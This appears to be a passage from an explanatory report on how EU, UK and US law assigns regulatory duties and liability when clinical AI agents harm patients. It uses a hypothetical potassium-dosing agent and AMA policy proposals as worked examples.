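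Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That would cover the patient who complains three months after her dose changed, but a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may lose evidence it needs to defend itself against a patient who sues two years later. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to contain everything the model read.

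The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for the uses it lists separately. If a class IIb device changed a patient's dose, she wouldn't have that right under this provision, though she might have rights under data protection or medical law.

#### When these duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the separately listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2026, therefore, an agent that is high-risk because it is a medical device doesn't have to meet Articles 12 to 14, and its hospital doesn't have to meet Article 26. Rule 11 and the rest of the Medical Device Regulation already apply.

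The duties may change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Rule 11 and removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers complain that they would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The complaint is fair where the laws duplicate each other, as on risk management, but device law covers how hospitals should supervise software in much less detail than the AI Act does.

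### The United Kingdom and the American states

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates clinical AI mainly under device rules from 2002, which put much software in the lowest class. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The MHRA has been testing how to regulate AI devices through its AI Airlock programme, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework. Until the rules change, a company could sell some agents in Britain with less outside scrutiny than in the EU.

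Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to count as a medical device, while many American hospitals buy similar tools as ordinary office software.

Several American states have added their own rules, mostly about telling patients when AI is used and keeping a professional in charge. California requires health providers to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed don't need the label. Another California law bars AI from implying that it is a licensed health professional.

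The potassium agent's message about the new dose would need a label if the agent sent it alone, but not if a doctor reviewed it. This exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor's review makes the label unnecessary. But physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues often sent faulty drafts unedited, and a patient who received one under this rule would not know that AI had written it.

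Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care, and requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records that the AI creates. Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. None of these laws sets a general limit on what an agent may do in a hospital. Utah has instead waived rules for its prescription pilot.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further than Utah. An AMA resolution describes it as exploring whether FDA-approved AI could prescribe drugs. Allowing this would be a large change, because prescribing law is written for human prescribers, who can lose their licences.

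### The physician's double bind

Device law mainly governs what a company may sell. When a patient is harmed, American courts apply malpractice law to the clinician and negligence or product liability law to the company. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in malpractice law, in which a physician may be blamed both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice.

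Suppose the potassium agent recommends a lower dose of spironolactone. If the doctor approves the change and the patient's heart failure gets worse, a lawyer can ask why she trusted the software. If she rejects it and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm, the lawyer can ask why she ignored a correct warning. In both cases, the trace would record the recommendation, her response and perhaps how many seconds she took.

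Malpractice liability depends on whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation from the software and follows the accepted guideline has a good defence, even if the recommendation turns out to have been right. Her position is worse if she rejects advice that matches the guideline.

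*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had received AI advice about a drug dose before a patient came to harm. They judged the physician more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection. The participants read short descriptions online and didn't hear expert witnesses, so real juries might decide differently.

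The standard of care can also change. If most clinics start using agents to follow up blood tests, a doctor who overlooks a result may have to explain why they didn't use one. In 2024, the AMA's priorities for state policy already included physicians' liability for the "use or non-use" of AI tools.

### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite Habli and colleagues, who argue that nobody involved in AI-assisted care can "robustly fulfill the traditional conditions of moral accountability." The two conditions are control over the decision and its consequences, and enough knowledge of what one is doing and what could follow from it.

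The potassium example shows why both are difficult to meet. The doctor who approves the order controls whether it goes out, but she may not know that the agent relied on an old medication list. The developer understands how the agent was built but knows nothing about this patient. The hospital chose the agent and its permissions without knowing what the agent would do in this patient's case. All three contributed to the harm, but each lacked some important knowledge or control.

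This seems right about individual decisions, but it understates the responsibility of organisations. A hospital that lets an agent change doses without approval has made its own decision, and it can learn a good deal about the risk beforehand. If testing suggested one harmful error in 1,000 cases and the hospital went ahead with 10,000 cases, it should have expected about ten such errors. It couldn't have known which patients would be harmed, but it controlled whether to accept that risk and knew roughly how large it was.

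The law can also compensate patients without finding anyone morally to blame. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they were careful. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault. If vendors and hospitals paid for a similar fund for injuries from AI agents, patients would not have to argue about who understood the software. However, a vendor with a dangerous agent might pay little more than a careful vendor, unless contributions rose with the harm each vendor's agents had caused.

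### Should liability move as autonomy grows?

Some legal scholars propose that liability should depend on how autonomous the AI is. On Liu and Liu's scale, a physician would carry most of the responsibility at A1, where she decides and acts herself. At A3, where nobody approves the individual case, the developer and the hospital would carry more of it. The idea is appealing because it places liability on whoever had the best chance of preventing the harm.

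The AMA has held for years that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures or misdiagnoses and must accept it, according to an earlier policy reported by Nashville Medical News. The policy also says that anyone who requires the use of an AI system should take on all the resulting liability.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that this approach needs a clear boundary between assistive and autonomous systems, when in practice people dispute where that boundary lies. Courts could avoid some of these disputes by asking whether a person approved the particular order, because the level of a single action is easier to determine than that of a whole product. But a person may formally approve an order without really making the decision. If a doctor has ten minutes to review 60 drafts, the agent's actions are at A2 on paper, although it is deciding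 nearly everything.

A rule based on formal levels would also give vendors a reason to keep an approval step that prevented no errors, if one click moved liability from the company to the physician. Madeleine Elish calls a person in the physician's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A better test would be whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake. Courts would find this harder to judge, but they could use the hospital's staffing records and the agent's trace as evidence.

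### What the AMA wants

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health-care organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when they have little control over how the software is developed or deployed.

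*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's legal costs. Suppose a court orders a vendor to pay $600,000 and a hospital to pay $400,000 for an injury. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it could end up paying the full $1 million. The court's division of responsibility would then have no effect on the vendor's costs, and the vendor would have less reason to fix the fault.

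Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products they require physicians to use.

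In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the potassium case, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. Protecting her seems fair then, but less so if she could have opened the chart with the correct information in one click and didn't.

The protection therefore depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell physicians to check every order, one who approves an order without reading it hasn't used the product as intended and would lose the protection. Vendors could exploit this by writing instructions that no busy physician could follow. Legislators could prevent that by protecting physicians who reviewed orders as carefully as their working conditions reasonably allowed.

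Protecting physicians from liability could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. The insurance requirement is meant to deal with this, but "adequate" cover for software is different from adequate cover for a doctor, because a bad update could harm patients at every hospital that installs it, while a careless physician usually harms one patient at a time. If 200 patients each had a claim worth $300,000, the total would be $60 million, which could easily bankrupt a start-up with $5 million of cover.

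Physicians miss most of the errors in AI output even though they can be sued, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't seem to make them reliable checkers. It may still make them somewhat more careful, but no study has measured how much less careful they would be if they were shielded from liability.

#### No licence for AI

Also in November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

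Licensing lets a state board investigate clinicians, discipline them and bar them from practice. These powers do not work in the usual way on software. If a board withdrew an agent's licence, the company might release a new version under another name the next day. A licensing system for AI would therefore have to make a company answerable for every version it sells.

However, refusing to license AI doesn't settle how much it may do. Utah let software handle prescription renewals through an agreement with a company, without licensing the software as a physician. Even if the AMA's policy succeeded completely, agents could still work at A3.

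### Getting a case through court

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He added that different parties are responsible in different cases.

Bettelheim also describes a contrasting case in Alabama, where the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was sued after a patient's death. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors of advisory tools will probably rely on similar terms. This argument should be much weaker for an agent that changes a dose without approval, since no doctor makes the final decision.

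According to Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warned that patients may also struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design and to prove that the AI caused the harm. The companies and hospitals may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability to another party. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a report with Cohen, thought courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues. These views are compatible, because courts can be able to resolve such cases but never hear from patients who can't afford an expert to examine the software.

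FDA approval can make a patient's case harder to win. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that devices approved through the FDA's most demanding route are largely protected from state-law claims that their design was unsafe. Most devices take easier routes and get less protection. If agents that adjust drugs eventually went through the demanding route, they would be better tested, but patients they harmed might have fewer ways to claim compensation.

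The EU is making claims against software companies easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A separate proposal on AI liability would have helped people bring claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

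### If the potassium agent stops the wrong drug

Suppose the clinic now lets the agent stop drugs as well as lower doses. The agent should stop the patient's spironolactone, but it puts the wrong drug code on the order and stops her bisoprolol, a beta-blocker that also protects her heart. She keeps taking spironolactone, her potassium rises further, and she is admitted to intensive care with a dangerous heart rhythm.

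The probable targets of an American lawsuit would depend on what caused the error and whether a doctor approved it:

| Cause | A doctor approved the order (A2) | The agent had standing permission (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong code | The doctor, the hospital and the vendor | The vendor and the hospital |
| The hospital's drug list had the codes mixed up | The hospital, and the doctor if the screen showed the wrong drug | The hospital, and the vendor if the agent should have detected the conflict |
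| The hospital turned off approval against the vendor's instructions | Not applicable | Mainly the hospital |

At A2, the doctor's liability would depend on what the approval screen showed. If it showed "Stop bisoprolol" under a note about spironolactone, a competent colleague would probably have noticed the mismatch. If it showed only "Apply recommended medication change", the vendor and the hospital would bear much more responsibility. Under the AMA's proposals, the doctor would be protected if she had used the agent as intended, and the hospital would be responsible if it had required her to use it.

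At A3, no doctor approves the agent's actions, but the medical director who signed its scope of practice might have to defend that decision. The safety case would help the director if it showed that the clinic had carefully tested the agent on stopping drugs, but would hurt if the clinic had tested it only on repeat blood tests and then extended its permissions without new evidence.

Device law would matter too, because the vendor might have sold the agent in the US as exempt decision support, with instructions that a clinician must review every recommendation. By giving the agent standing permission, the hospital would have used it for something the vendor never claimed it could do. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, a hospital that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. Few hospitals are equipped to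 act as manufacturers, so one that wants to switch off an approval step should first get the vendor's written agreement that the product is authorised for that use.

The trace would probably be the deciding evidence, because it could show whether the wrong code came from the agent or from the hospital's drug list, what the approval screen displayed, and which version of the model was running. If the vendor holds the only copy, the patient and the hospital depend on a company with a strong interest in the outcome. A hospital can avoid this by securing a right to its own copy in the contract and keeping that copy for as long as a patient could bring a claim.
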